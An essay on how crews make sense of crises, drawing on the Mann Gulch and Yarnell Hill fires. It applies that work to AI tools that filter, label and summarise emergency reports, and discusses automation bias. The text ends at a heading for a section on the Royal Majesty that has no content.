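# Team sensemaking in crises when AI supplies the interpretation

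## How crews make sense of a crisis, and how the Mann Gulch crew stopped

Sensemaking is the shared, continuing work of deciding what is going on. People do it while they are acting, and they judge the result more by whether it is plausible than by whether it is proven. Wildfire crews, airline pilots, emergency-room staff and disaster-response officials all rely on it because events in a crisis move faster than anyone can establish the facts. Software now does some of this work. Alarm systems identify the fault, mapping tools draw the edge of the fire, and language models summarize an hour of radio traffic in a paragraph. A team given a ready account of events still has to notice what does not fit it, drop it if it is wrong, and keep functioning as a team in the meantime.

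The best-known case of a team losing those abilities comes from a forest fire that killed thirteen men in Mann Gulch, Montana, on 5 August 1949. The organisational theorist Karl Weick made the fire famous among scholars. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) used it to ask why organisations break down and how they could be made more resilient. Introna (2018), in *Organization Studies*, remarks that Weick's account of sensemaking has become canonical in many ways. Firefighters read him too, and Butcher's Academy of Management article on Weick, who died in 2026, lists Forest Service publications and federal leadership training materials that use his work.

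### The fire

Lightning probably started the fire on the afternoon of 4 August, in a dead tree on the ridge above Mann Gulch, a funnel-shaped valley that opens onto the Missouri River. The next day the temperature reached 97 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fire danger rating was 74 out of 100. The Forest Service sent smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into roadless country to reach fires while they are still small. Sixteen flew out of Missoula at 2:30 p.m. One was airsick, stayed on the plane and resigned when he got back. The other fifteen were on the ground by 4:10. Turbulence had forced the pilot up to 2,000 feet for the drop instead of the usual 1,200. The radio's parachute did not open, and the crew's radio was smashed when it hit the ground.

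In the gulch they joined James Harrison, a local fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours. The men gathered their scattered gear, ate, and set off at about 5:10. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, had scouted ahead with Harrison and worried that the thick forest near the landing site could be a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the men across to the north side of the gulch and down towards the river, where they could approach the fire from upwind. Dodge and Harrison stopped for a quick meal, then caught up with the men at 5:40, and Dodge took the head of the line.

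A few minutes later Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead, between the crew and the river. He turned the men round and led them back up the gulch, angling towards the ridge. In *Mann Gulch Fire*, a Forest Service report, Rothermel (1993) used mathematical models of fire spread to estimate how fast the fire and the crew were moving.

| Stretch of the retreat | Distance | Crew's speed | Fire's speed |
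|---|---|---|---|
| Turnaround (about 5:45) to the order to drop tools (5:53) | 450 yards | 170 ft/min | 170–280 ft/min |
| Order to drop tools to the escape fire (5:55) | 240 yards | 360 ft/min | 360–610 ft/min |
| Beyond the escape fire, for the slowest men | about 100 yards | about 400 ft/min | 600–750 ft/min |

Rothermel warns that nobody can verify these reconstructed estimates, but the pattern is clear enough. The men were climbing out of timber into tall dry grass, where the wind could reach the flames, so the fire gained speed faster than they did.

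When Dodge told the men to drop their heavy tools, the fire was 75 to 100 yards behind them. Two minutes later, with the flames about 50 yards away, he stopped and lit the grass in front of him to burn off a patch of hillside, so that the main fire would have no fuel there. He told the men to lie down in the ashes with him, but someone answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and nobody joined him.

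Dodge lay face down in the burnt patch while the main fire passed over, and was able to sit up at 6:10. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey climbed straight to the rock wall below the ridge, found a crevice in it and got through unburned. Hellman also made it over the ridge, but died of his burns the next day. Harrison's watch stopped at 5:56. Thirteen of the sixteen men died, and 450 others took five more days to control the fire.

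### What making sense of it involved

A cue is a piece of information that someone picks out as meaningful. A frame is the explanation into which people fit their cues. The Mann Gulch crew arrived with a frame. The spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", the smokejumpers' name for a fire that the crew would have under control by ten o'clock the next morning.

The men took cues from the fire and from one another. In Weick's telling, the flames on the south slope looked intense, but one of the jumpers, David Navon, was photographing them and the foreman had stopped for supper, which suggested to the crew that the fire could not be that bad. Flames below the crew, on the side of the gulch where it was walking to safety, were an anomaly, a cue that does not fit the current frame. An anomaly can prompt people to replace their frame, which is called reframing, but they can also keep the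 old frame after cues contradict it, which is called fixation. Weick essentially accuses the crew of fixation, writing of a "stubborn belief" in the 10:00 fire.

The men also had a role structure, in which each man's position determined what he did and whom he listened to. The leader sized up the fire, picked the trail, set the pace and looked for escape routes. The second in command walked at the back, repeated orders and checked that people understood them. Everyone else cleared the ground around the fire. The men were largely relative strangers, and a role structure lets such people work together.

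Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020), in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, list the seven properties that Weick gave sensemaking in a 1995 book. It is social, as with the photographs and the supper. It depends on identity, since people may read a situation as firefighters or as men running for their lives. It works backwards from what has already happened, which Weick summed up as "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" It starts from a few extracted cues, it never stops, and it aims at plausibility before accuracy. Finally, it is "enactive", meaning that people produce part of the situation they then have to interpret. Dodge did this literally when he lit a second fire in front of men who were still trying to understand the first.

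Decision making, which is easy to confuse with sensemaking, starts once people know what the question is. Dodge, the foreman, had a decision to make at the turnaround because he could see the fire and choose a direction. The men behind him, on Weick's account, could not see why he was leading them away from the river, so they had nothing to decide until they had some answer to that.

Situation awareness is how accurately a person or team perceives and understands the current situation and projects how it will develop. An observer who knows the true situation can score it. Sallee's statement to the official inquiry, which Rothermel quotes, covers all three parts. He saw the fire burning on top of the ridge, he "decided it wasn't bad", and he thought it would probably not burn much more that night. His perception was right, but his projection was badly wrong. Sensemaking is how he reached that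 estimate, and how he and the others would have had to reach a better one.

A shared mental model is the overlap in team members' understanding of the task, the situation and one another's roles. A shared model can still be false, as when everyone in a crew wrongly expects a small fire. At the escape fire, Dodge and his crew no longer understood the situation in the same way. Dodge saw the burnt patch as a shelter, but nothing the others knew about foremen or fires suggested this to them. Sensemaking would have meant closing that gap, but by Rothermel's estimate the men stopped beside Dodge for no more than fifteen seconds.

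### Why Weick thought sense and structure fell together

Weick identifies two events that weakened the crew's role structure. One was Dodge's decision to send Hellman ahead with the crew, which left nobody at the back to repeat orders and put a man in front who was more used to passing on orders than choosing a route. The line stretched out, and Navon tried to lead it. The other was the order to drop tools. The men were on that hillside to fight the fire with those tools, and a firefighter who throws his away has to ask what he is now. Weick answers that each man became an endangered individual looking after himself. By the time Dodge called them into the ashes, they no longer saw him as a foreman whose strange orders deserved the benefit of the doubt.

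Weick called the result a "cosmology episode", a term from his 1985 essay on computers. People ordinarily take it for granted that events fit together and that change is orderly. In a cosmology episode, they suddenly and deeply feel that this is no longer so. The experience is shattering because they lose their explanation of events and the means of rebuilding it at the same time. Weick also called the feeling *vu jàdé*, the reverse of déjà vu. The place is wholly unfamiliar, and a person in it doesn't know where he is or whom to turn to.

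In its second half, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* describes the mechanism as a feedback loop between how much structure a group has and how much sense its members can make of events. If a loss of either one reduces the other, any loss leads to further losses. Weick follows Freud, who held that panic breaks out because a group has disintegrated, not the other way round.

The loop between sense and structure settles down only if one of its two links is inverse, so that a loss of one produces a gain in the other. Confusion might make people pay more attention to one another, so that they close up the line, call out what they see, and ask who is leading. This added structure would help restore sense. Weakening ties might instead make each person work harder to understand events, which would also steady the loop. If both links were inverse, they would amplify a change just as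 two direct links do.

Weick cites the survivors as evidence. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and when Rumsey collapsed into a juniper bush just over the ridge, Sallee stood and looked at him until he got up. Dodge went on giving orders as if he still had a crew. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three men, and Rothermel's account complicates it. Sallee and Rumsey took the shortest and steepest way to the ridge. A third jumper had their company on the climb as far as the foot of the rock wall, but he missed the crevice and died a few hundred feet away.

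### Four sources of resilience

Weick proposed four things that might keep a group from unravelling in this way. The first is improvisation, or *bricolage*, which means making order out of whatever is to hand. People under threat tend to fall back on their most practised response, which in the gulch was running. Dodge instead came up with the escape fire. He had worked mostly in timber, where such a fire burns too slowly to be useful, so he was not repeating a technique he knew. Weick guesses that he recombined familiar pieces, among them the Forest Service's rules for emergencies, which were to start a backfire if possible, get to thin fuel near a ridge top, turn into the fire and work through it, and choose the spot where the fire would hit. Weick concedes that the escape fire fits all four rules only "if we stretch a bit".

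In a "virtual role system", each member keeps the whole crew's roles in his head. If the second in command disappears, someone else can start repeating orders. If the foreman does something baffling, a man who can imagine himself as foreman has a chance of working out why. Dodge's order was correct, but it persuaded nobody. An AI that gives correct orders might well have the same difficulty.

The psychologist John Meacham's term "attitude of wisdom" means knowing things without too much confidence or caution. Weick thinks both extremes stop people from being curious, because the overconfident believe they already know and the overcautious fear finding out more. The crew's record encouraged overconfidence, and a crew whose job is to put fires out before they grow will not learn much about big ones.

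The last of the four is respectful interaction, which Weick takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Members should be willing to act on what others report, report honestly themselves, and keep their own perceptions while trying to reconcile them with others'. This requires talk, and Weick was struck by how little the crew talked during the three-and-a-half-hour episode. The plane was loud, the men were spread out collecting cargo, and then they were out of breath.

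These proposals come from a single disaster, with no comparison crew. The closest comparison is in Rothermel's report. In August 1985 a crown fire, one that runs through the treetops, trapped 73 firefighters on the Butte fire in Idaho for one to two hours. They stayed together, followed orders and kept in radio contact, and their leaders moved them from hotter ground to cooler. Nobody tried to run, and they all survived. This fits Weick's proposals well, but each firefighter also had a reflective shelter, and they had already cleared safety zones larger than football fields. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and safety zones. We can't tell from this case how much the crew's discipline added.

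### How much of the story the evidence supports

Weick did no fieldwork on the fire. He relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Dodge had died five years after the fire, and Maclean did not begin collecting documents until 1976. In July 1978 Maclean took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch and compared their memories with physical traces, such as the wooden cross that marked where Dodge had lit his fire. Their memories were more accurate for what happened after they reached safety than for the minutes before, which are the minutes Weick's theory is about. The timing of events is also uncertain. Weick reports that a member of the Forest Service inquiry persuaded Sallee, Rumsey and a ranger to change their testimony about it, and that one recovered watch read 5:42. Sallee and Rumsey can no longer be interviewed. According to *The Run For The Top*, an article on a smokejumpers'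 website, Rumsey died in a plane crash in 1980 and Sallee died in 2014.

Weick defended the data by checking Maclean's sources against a textbook list of fifteen threats to validity, and found that they countered twelve. That is a fair reply to doubts about where people stood and when, but it doesn't address Weick's own part of the argument, which concerns the men's loss of identity and their sense that the universe was no longer orderly. He is more careful about this than many who cite him, and writes only that the men "may have felt" it.

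Thomas Basbøll, a persistent critic of sensemaking research, has checked the paper against Maclean's book. In *Error and Blame, part 1*, Basbøll (2015) first objects to the claim that the crew stubbornly believed they faced a ten o'clock fire. Smokejumpers in 1949 used that name for every fire they jumped on, and Forest Service policy since the 1930s had been to control fires by that hour. The phrase expressed a goal and an attitude, so it is little evidence of how anyone had sized up this fire. The crew also gave up that goal. Basbøll quotes Maclean as writing that the men had lost their earlier bliss, because attacking from the rear "would make the job last longer". He finds no passage in which they ignore signs of danger. The terrain hid the fire from them as it turned deadly.

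Basbøll seems right about the timetable. Weick's own paper is inconsistent here, since it also describes a crew that "grows uneasy" when the fire stops behaving like a 10:00 fire. But the men may have come to expect a longer job without expecting danger. Sallee and Rumsey both said that the crew was not worried about safety when Dodge caught up at 5:40. Rothermel suspects that even at the turnaround the men did not grasp how serious things were, and he mentions Navon's photographs as a sign of it. So a weaker version of the claim still holds, that the men believed they were safe even after they stopped expecting an easy fire. That belief is hard to call stubborn, because the cue that contradicted it came into view only about ten minutes before most of them died.

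Weick's conflicting accounts of the tools are a worse problem. As Basbøll noted in *Hang On to Your Tools?* (2009), Weick's 1993 paper says the crew dissolved because the men dropped their tools, while his 1996 article says the fire caught them because they didn't. Basbøll concludes that the tools had no bearing on what happened. Rothermel reports that searchers found all the tools within a circle 100 feet across. The crew was therefore still together when Dodge ordered the men to drop them, and if it broke up, it did so afterwards, as Weick's argument requires. But men of unequal speed running up a steep slope would also have drawn apart in the two minutes after the order, whatever they felt about their identity.

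Rothermel's account of the escape fire is even stronger evidence against the claim that the crew's sensemaking collapsed. Some of the crew, perhaps all of them, stopped to see what Dodge was doing and listen to him, which suggests that he still had some authority. Sallee and Rumsey thought he meant his fire as a screen between them and the main fire, so they ran up along its edge, which led them to the crevice. Their frame was wrong, but they acted on it at once. For those two men, at least, it is more accurate to say that sensemaking continued to the end under impossible conditions than that it collapsed.

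The dispute over leadership is also a moral one. Weick wrote of "multiple failures of leadership" and observed that Dodge had not built his team in advance. He then hedged, saying the cause might have been poor training, a culture of individual work, or the fact that even the best leaders suffer when structures break down. Basbøll, in *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015), replies that Maclean, Weick's only source, held that the men did not panic and that Dodge performed admirably. He adds that blaming what happened on the slope leaves out the policy that put the men there. The Forest Service's own inquiry in 1949 had also blamed events on the slope, clearing those who sent the crew and finding that the men would have lived had they heeded Dodge. Basbøll also complains that sensemaking scholars judge their own accounts by plausibility, the standard they describe crews using, when readers are entitled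 to ask for the truth.

Other researchers have kept the theory but disputed its emphasis. In *Ecological sensemaking*, Whiteman and Cooper (2011) reanalysed the Mann Gulch data and concluded that Weick and others had underrated the landscape and people's skill at reading it. Rothermel's figures fit this conclusion well. The most important cue of the last ten minutes may have been the thinning trees and the grass underfoot, and Rothermel thinks the crew may not have recognised what the change meant. In *Sensemaking Revisited*, Holt and Cornelissen (2014) returned to Weick's reading of the fire to argue that mood plays a part in sensemaking.

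### Yarnell Hill

On 30 June 2013 a wildfire at Yarnell Hill, Arizona, killed nineteen members of the Granite Mountain hotshots, an elite ground crew from the nearby city of Prescott. Unlike the near-strangers in Mann Gulch, they trained together, travelled together and stayed largely intact from season to season. They had been standing on burnt ground, called "the black" by firefighters, which was safe because it had no fuel left. They left it to walk to a homestead that was supposed to be completely safe from fire. On the way they crossed an unburnt hillside where a ridge hid the approaching flames, and the fire overran them a quarter of a mile short of the homestead. One member, posted elsewhere as a lookout, survived.

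Parrish and colleagues put the failure at an earlier stage than Weick did. In the four-step model they use, something in the environment changes; people act, and their actions change the situation they face (enactment); they pick out some cues and simplify them (selection); and they keep the resulting explanation (retention). They argue that the crew at Yarnell Hill was caught in a "trigger trap", in which the fire and the weather changed so often that the crew kept having to start over before it could settle on an explanation.

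Parrish and colleagues' own evidence does not fit well with the idea that the hotshots were stuck at the beginning of the sensemaking process. A forecast at 2:02 p.m. warned of possible thunderstorms with winds of 35 to 45 miles per hour, but those winds did not come. A second forecast, at 3:26, warned of winds of 40 to 50. The wind shifted at about 3:50, and the dangerous gusts reached the south end of the fire at 4:30. The official investigators thought the crew might have mistaken the earlier shift for the one in the forecast. If so, the hotshots had moved past the beginning of the process and concluded too soon that the dangerous wind had come and gone. Parrish and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest that false alarms had made the crew less alert to the later warning.

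Enactment explains more, because the crew changed what it could see by walking off the burnt ground and limited what everyone else knew by not reporting the move clearly. The investigators suggested that the hotshots may have wanted to avoid adding to heavy radio traffic, since they thought they were going from one safe place to another. For the half hour before the deaths, the commanders had almost no direct information about them. The last clear report was that Granite Mountain was "in the black", meaning on burnt ground, and the commanders continued to assume it was there.

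All of this is inferred from documents. Parrish and colleagues interviewed nobody, as they acknowledge, and the men who could have explained the decision died. But the case does count against one part of Weick's argument. The crew had a settled role structure, and nothing in the record suggests that it broke down before the fire arrived, so a team can meet disaster without first disintegrating. The failure at Yarnell Hill was in the structure connecting the crew to people outside it. When the fire reached the hotshots, a tanker aircraft carrying 11,400 gallons of retardant was circling nearby, but the aircraft's crew did not know where the hotshots were or whether they needed help.

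## What it means to hand interpretation to a machine

The commanders at Yarnell Hill could not see the hotshots, so they relied on a radio message that had gone out of date. People who run an emergency from a distance nearly always work from reports like that one, and somebody has to work out from them what is going on. In outsourced interpretation, a machine produces the first or only account of what the cues mean. The machine might be a language model that summarises emergency calls or a much simpler program that names the fault behind an alarm. A team that reaches its own view from the reports before consulting the software has not outsourced interpretation.

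A raw report is the original message, reading or observation, before any machine has filtered, labelled or summarised it. Most of what follows depends on how much of this processing lies between a team and its raw reports, as an invented example illustrates.

### Twelve reports from a flood

A river divides a small town. Mill Street, on the west bank, floods often. Eastside, on the other bank, is behind an earth levee. Four people in the emergency operations centre expect Mill Street to flood tonight and Eastside to stay dry. They receive twelve raw reports over about half an hour.

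| No. | Time (p.m.) | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02 | Bridge gauge | 4.1 metres, rising |
| 2 | 9:05 | Caller, Mill Street | Water over the kerb, wants sandbags |
| 3 | 9:07 | Police | Mill Street closed to traffic |
| 4 | 9:11 | Caller, Mill Street | Two elderly neighbours stuck upstairs |
| 5 | 9:14 | Caller, Eastside | Lawn soaking from below, though the rain stopped at noon |
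| 6 | 9:17 | Bridge gauge | 4.1 metres |
| 7 | 9:20 | Fire crew | Both neighbours out; Mill Street now waist-deep |
| 8 | 9:22 | Caller, Mill Street | Power out |
| 9 | 9:25 | Eastside care home | Should it move its 40 residents? |
| 10 | 9:29 | Volunteer on the levee | Muddy water at the foot, on the dry side, probably just rain |
| 11 | 9:32 | Bridge gauge | 4.1 metres |
| 12 | 9:34 | Caller, place unknown | Child speaking Portuguese; line drops |

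The levee is failing from underneath. Muddy water is coming up behind it, which suggests that the water is carrying soil out of the bank. The gauge gives the same reading three times while the water on Mill Street rises from kerb height to waist height, so the gauge has jammed. No single report proves any of this, and someone who read all twelve might or might not work it out.

Now suppose that software processes the reports in five steps, each working on what the previous step produced.

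**Filtering** determines which reports reach the team. The program drops the two repeated gauge readings, the complaint about the lawn, which didn't ask for help, and the broken-off call from the child, leaving eight reports. Only the repeated readings showed that the gauge was jammed, so the team can no longer detect the problem, and the screen doesn't show that four reports were removed.

**Ranking** puts the eight messages in order of urgency. Those about Mill Street come first, and the volunteer's comes last because he offered a harmless explanation. All eight are still there, but they are no longer in chronological order, which makes it harder to see how fast the water rose on Mill Street. If the screen shows only five lines, nothing about the levee appears on it.

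**Labelling** gives each report a category. The volunteer's message becomes "surface water, minor". The team loses the word "muddy", which an engineer would have noticed, and the word "probably", which showed that the volunteer was guessing. The filter has already removed the report about the lawn, which would have contradicted him because it had not rained since noon.

**Explaining** joins the labelled reports into an account: the river is flooding Mill Street, the fire crew has completed one rescue, and rain has left some surface water in Eastside. The team can't tell how many people reported each thing, or whether any report was left out of the account. The volunteer's cue should have stood out as an anomaly, but it reaches the team already fitted to the frame, so someone would have to doubt a sentence that reads well to notice it.

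**Recommending** means telling the team what to do, for example to send both boats to Mill Street and advise the care home to stay put. This advice assumes the levee will hold. Without an explanation, the team can't see that assumption or the options the program didn't recommend. Dodge's men were in much the same position at the escape fire. He was right about what to do, but they hadn't seen what he had.

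The example is deliberately one-sided. A good language model might have connected the lawn, the mud and the gauge within seconds, and four tired people might have missed all of it. Dispatchers have also always filtered, ranked and labelled calls without software, because nobody can attend to everything. But filtering and labelling lose different information and need different remedies. A team that distrusts a label can open the message behind it, but it has no reason to look for a message it never learned of.

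Filtering and ranking should count at least partly as interpretation, even though neither produces a statement about the flood. A program can drop a wet lawn as irrelevant only if its rules or training already reflect some view of what matters in a flood. The four people may still form the first explicit account, but they form it from cues the machine picked.

### Three tests of degree

Outsourcing is a matter of degree, and three questions help to place an arrangement.

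If the four people talk for two minutes before they open the AI's summary, they will have their own account to compare it with. Otherwise, they will tend to read the reports as evidence for or against the summary. They then risk automation bias, the tendency to miss what a machine does not flag and to follow it when it is wrong.

*Can the team get back to the raw reports?* A link to the originals helps only if the team has time to read them and can understand them. At ten seconds each, twelve reports on a quiet night would take two minutes to read, but twelve hundred in a disaster would take three hours and twenty minutes. A dispatcher who speaks no Portuguese can replay the child's call but still depends on the machine for a translation.

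*Does the team have time to reject the AI's interpretation?* Suppose the care home needs 90 minutes to move its residents and the levee will fail at midnight, so the move has to start by 10:30. A summary that arrives at 9:35 leaves the team 55 minutes to question it and send someone to check the levee. If it arrives at 10:25, the team has five minutes and will in practice do whatever the summary recommends. The team also doesn't know when the levee will fail, so it can't tell how long it has to question the summary.

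An arrangement can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a system might keep every original message one click away but deliver its summary so late that the team has no time to read them.

### Interpreting is different from acting

An automatic CPR device automates an action that ambulance crews would otherwise do by hand. It keeps compressing a patient's chest while the crew moves the patient, which spares them a tiring job and leaves them to work out why the heart stopped. If the device breaks, somebody will see that the compressions have stopped, but there may be no visible sign when a machine's interpretation is wrong.

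*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency medical clinicians, also separates AI from automation, but by how the system was built. It defines AI as learning patterns from data and automation as following fixed procedures. That is reasonable for a study of new technology, but it differs from the distinction between interpreting and acting. For example, an alarm panel with fixed rules is interpreting when it names a fault, and a learned system that steers a drone is acting.

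Many machines both interpret and act. An automated defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm before it delivers or advises a shock. An automatic action can fail because the reading behind it is wrong. In the flood town, a pump set to start at 4.2 metres would never start, because the jammed gauge would keep reading 4.1.

### A crew that relies on a fire behaviour analyst

People depended on other people's interpretations long before they had computers. A fire behaviour analyst, for example, uses the weather, vegetation and terrain to forecast how a wildfire will spread. A crew on a slope often can't see the whole fire and has no time for the calculations, so the analyst forms the first account and passes it to the crew. If that is acceptable, why should the same forecast from a machine worry anyone?

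One advantage of a human analyst is that the crew can question them. A crew leader can ask over the radio what wind the forecast assumes, and the analyst can ask what wind the crew is feeling. An alarm panel doesn't allow this exchange. A language model can answer questions too, so the analyst's advantage over it is smaller. It is unclear, though, whether the model's answer describes how it arrived at the forecast or is just a plausible justification composed afterwards. People also justify their conclusions this way, but an analyst who has not looked at the east side of the fire usually knows it and can send someone to look.

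Shared danger seems to me-and-you common sense a reason for trust, but it separates people from machines less well than it first appears.

An analyst normally works at a command post and runs no more risk from the fire than a computer does. Dodge faced the same fire as his men on the slope, and they still ran past him. A human interpreter at a distance can also overrule the person who has the raw report in front of them, just as software might. One of the clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed was with a critical patient in a remote area and wanted a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet reached the scene said not to launch it. The two could not speak directly and relied on a third person to relay the findings. The clinician attributed the dispute partly to this and partly to a lack of trust.

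A more convincing difference between an analyst and software is who answers for mistakes. An analyst whose wrong forecast leads to deaths has to face an inquiry, and one who is often wrong gets a reputation for it. With software, the clinicians expected to be blamed themselves. Nine of the 25 raised liability, and one said that if the AI chose the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it." These are expectations, not court rulings. Accountability does not by itself make a forecast accurate, but it gives the interpreter a reason to admit doubt. It is a bad arrangement if the person who answers for an account has the least time to check it.

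Medicine offers some evidence on what remote human experts add. Paul (2006), in *Sensemaking in a Distributed Environment*, studied four projects in which rural health workers consulted specialists 200 to 400 miles away by video, and interviewed 52 people involved. One rural doctor, when asked how such cases had gone before, said, "We just took a wild-ass guess." The doctor had been able to telephone a specialist, but said it was not the same as looking. The specialists improved on what the doctor had, even though they shared no danger and were far from the patient. Without somebody else's interpretation, people may realistically have only a guess to rely on.

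In one of Paul's projects, a rural physician brought together infectious-disease specialists who favoured different treatments. She could hear where they disagreed, which a single forecast or summary would not have shown her. Software could also offer competing accounts if someone designed it to.

A crew that trusts an analyst's forecast without any way to question it or time to reject it has given up about as much as a crew that follows a program, so the three tests apply to both. The machine differs mainly in that it can't be held accountable and that one system can give the same mistaken interpretation to every crew on the fire.

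### Weick's warning about screens

Weick had worried about this eight years before he wrote about Mann Gulch. His 1985 essay "Cosmos vs. Chaos: Sense and Nonsense in Electronic Contexts", later reprinted in *Making Sense of the Organization*, introduced the term "cosmology episode" for a sudden loss of meaning that can occur when a computer represents an event in an incomplete, cryptic form. He later broadened the term and applied it to Mann Gulch, which became the most famous example even though the crew's only electronic device had smashed on landing.

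Weick argued that electronic representations become chaotic because the data are flawed and the people who handle them can take in only so much. He thought each problem made the other worse. In the flood town, a jammed gauge would make the other reports harder to reconcile, and a team busy reconciling them would be less likely to check the gauge.

The essay names five things that people do less of at a terminal than away from it.

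- They act less. Someone at the levee can put a hand in the water and see whether it is muddy, but someone at a screen can only look at the reading.
- They compare less, so a single source can go unchecked. Asking a language model the same question twice is a poor substitute for asking a neighbour by the river.
- They socialise less, and have fewer chances to find out that a colleague reads the same figures differently.
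- They pause less, because new data keep arriving.
- They consolidate less, meaning that they don't put the pieces together into a pattern that they could carry to the next event.

Paul extended the argument to all seven of Weick's properties of sensemaking, drawing on the 1985 essay and Weick's later work. Information technology delivers material faster than people can comprehend it, which hinders the looking back that sensemaking requires. It conveys data and reasons better than emotion, tone or story. It also encourages people to be detached and passive, and Weick held that nobody makes sense of events well that way.

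Weick's list of five deficiencies has held up better than his diagnosis. He had in mind screens that were hard to understand, whereas a language model produces a fluent paragraph in which everything seems to fit. A team reading one is unlikely to feel that the universe has stopped making sense. If the paragraph is wrong, the shock would come later, when events contradict it and the team has no account of its own to fall back on. This is an inference, and Weick's essay was also an argument without an experiment behind it. But the five deficiencies seem to apply to a good summary at least as much as to a bad display, because a good summary removes the team's reason to investigate for itself.

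### How far teams have gone

Emergency call centres are further along in adopting AI than most of the field. In March 2025 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* that AI was entering the centres gradually as a decision-support tool, partly because of staff shortages. Carey's *Survey* (2026), which reports on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, says that 42 per cent of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI by December 2026.

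SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), published the same day, appears to describe the same survey but gives a much higher figure, probably because it also counts centres that are "exploring" AI. The lower figure, 42 per cent, includes pilots and evaluations, so the share of centres that use AI routinely must be smaller. The research came from APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, which sells technology to these centres and has an interest in the result.

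The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Even these tasks involve interpretation, though less obviously than recommending evacuations does. A transcript loses the caller's tone and the background noise, and a translation is hard to check for the reason given above. Handing non-emergency calls to a machine also requires a person or program to filter out the emergencies first. The Eastside resident with the wet lawn would very likely have gone to the non-emergency line.

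Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical 911 calls in 2023 and did so for more than two years without the public knowing, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that the technology could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that the department did not address the warning before deploying the system, and that experts have called for it to suspend use until a public evaluation is complete. Neither article establishes that the software misjudged a call. But if the system interprets some callers less accurately, dispatchers will get a worse account of those callers' emergencies and may not know which accounts are affected.

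Ambulance crews seem to use AI much less. The clinicians in Hou and colleagues' study rarely used it during a call, and then mostly to search the medical literature. They used general-purpose tools afterwards, to write reports and review what had happened. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians worried about accuracy and invented answers, and 13 said such systems lack the judgement and feel for context the work requires. One said software could miss the context when the lighting and audio were bad and the scene was combative. Because the participants were 25 volunteers, the study is better evidence of what clinicians fear than of how common those fears are.

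*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, counted 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that emergency management offices can buy. Fifty-three per cent of the products serve disaster response, and only 12 per cent serve preparedness. More than 40 per cent are general-purpose products not designed for emergencies. Most state and local offices are still in the earliest stages of adopting AI, and the early adopters are mainly the larger and richer ones. RAND relied almost entirely on public information, so its count describes the market, not how teams use the products in a disaster.

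Two of its findings matter for the three tests. Most products cover a narrow slice of a task, and one in five needs another product to work. An office that combines them may have one program summarising what another has labelled, as in the flood example, leaving staff two or three steps removed from the raw reports. Most products also need a continuous internet connection, which disasters tend to cut. A team that has let software form its accounts could then be left with no account of its own. Jensen and colleagues add that most products do little to help organisations coordinate with one another.

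Demand is strongest for the kinds of AI output that replace the most interpretation. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 organisations. Emergency managers named situational awareness for decisions as their top challenge, and synthesising information for decision support was among the promising uses. They also worried about losing oversight and impairing human judgement. Short staffing might lead them to accept these risks. More than half of local emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. In an office like that, the machine's account may be the only one, because there is no team to produce another.

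It is still unclear whether language models can do this work well. Jensen and colleagues list the question among the critical research questions that funders should fund. Testing a model on emergency tasks without a team would answer only part of the question. In the flood town, such a test could measure how often the model detects the failing levee, but not whether the four people reading its summary would notice when the model missed it.

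## Noticing what does not fit

The four people in the flood town could catch the model's mistake only if something struck them as odd, and that depended on what they expected. A call about water rising through a lawn in Eastside would seem odd to a team that believed the levee was holding. A team that already suspected the levee was failing would take the call as confirmation, and a team that had never thought about the levee would treat it as only a report of a wet lawn.

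People can describe a known signal, such as smoke above a ridge or a gauge entering its red zone, before it happens. They can then look for it whatever else they believe, and a researcher can count how often they find it. But nobody can list every anomaly in advance, because what counts as an anomaly depends on the frame.

Software is therefore more reliable with signals than with misfits, although it can look for both. A program could compare the bridge gauge with the reports from Mill Street and flag that only one shows rising water, provided someone had thought to connect the two. A language model could address a broader question, such as which of the twelve reports count against the belief that Eastside will stay dry. But the team would probably have to ask, and a team that took its frame from a summary may never have put that belief into words.

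The distinction between known signals and anomalies also limits what experiments can show. Researchers need a right answer to score people against, so they mostly test known signals. Much of the evidence about anomalies comes from accidents, which researchers cannot rerun without the machine to see what difference it made.

### Automation bias and complacency

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, divides automation bias into omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing what the machine does not flag. A commission error is following the machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. The flood team makes an omission error if it ignores the levee because no alarm has sounded. It makes a commission error if it tells the care home to stay put because the program recommends it, despite having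 the volunteer's report of muddy water.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This definition fits commission errors better than omission errors, since people who miss a problem the system didn't flag may never have come across any contradictory information.

Complacency is a failure to keep checking a machine that usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most crises create these conditions. The review found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. It also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

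### The *Royal Majesty*

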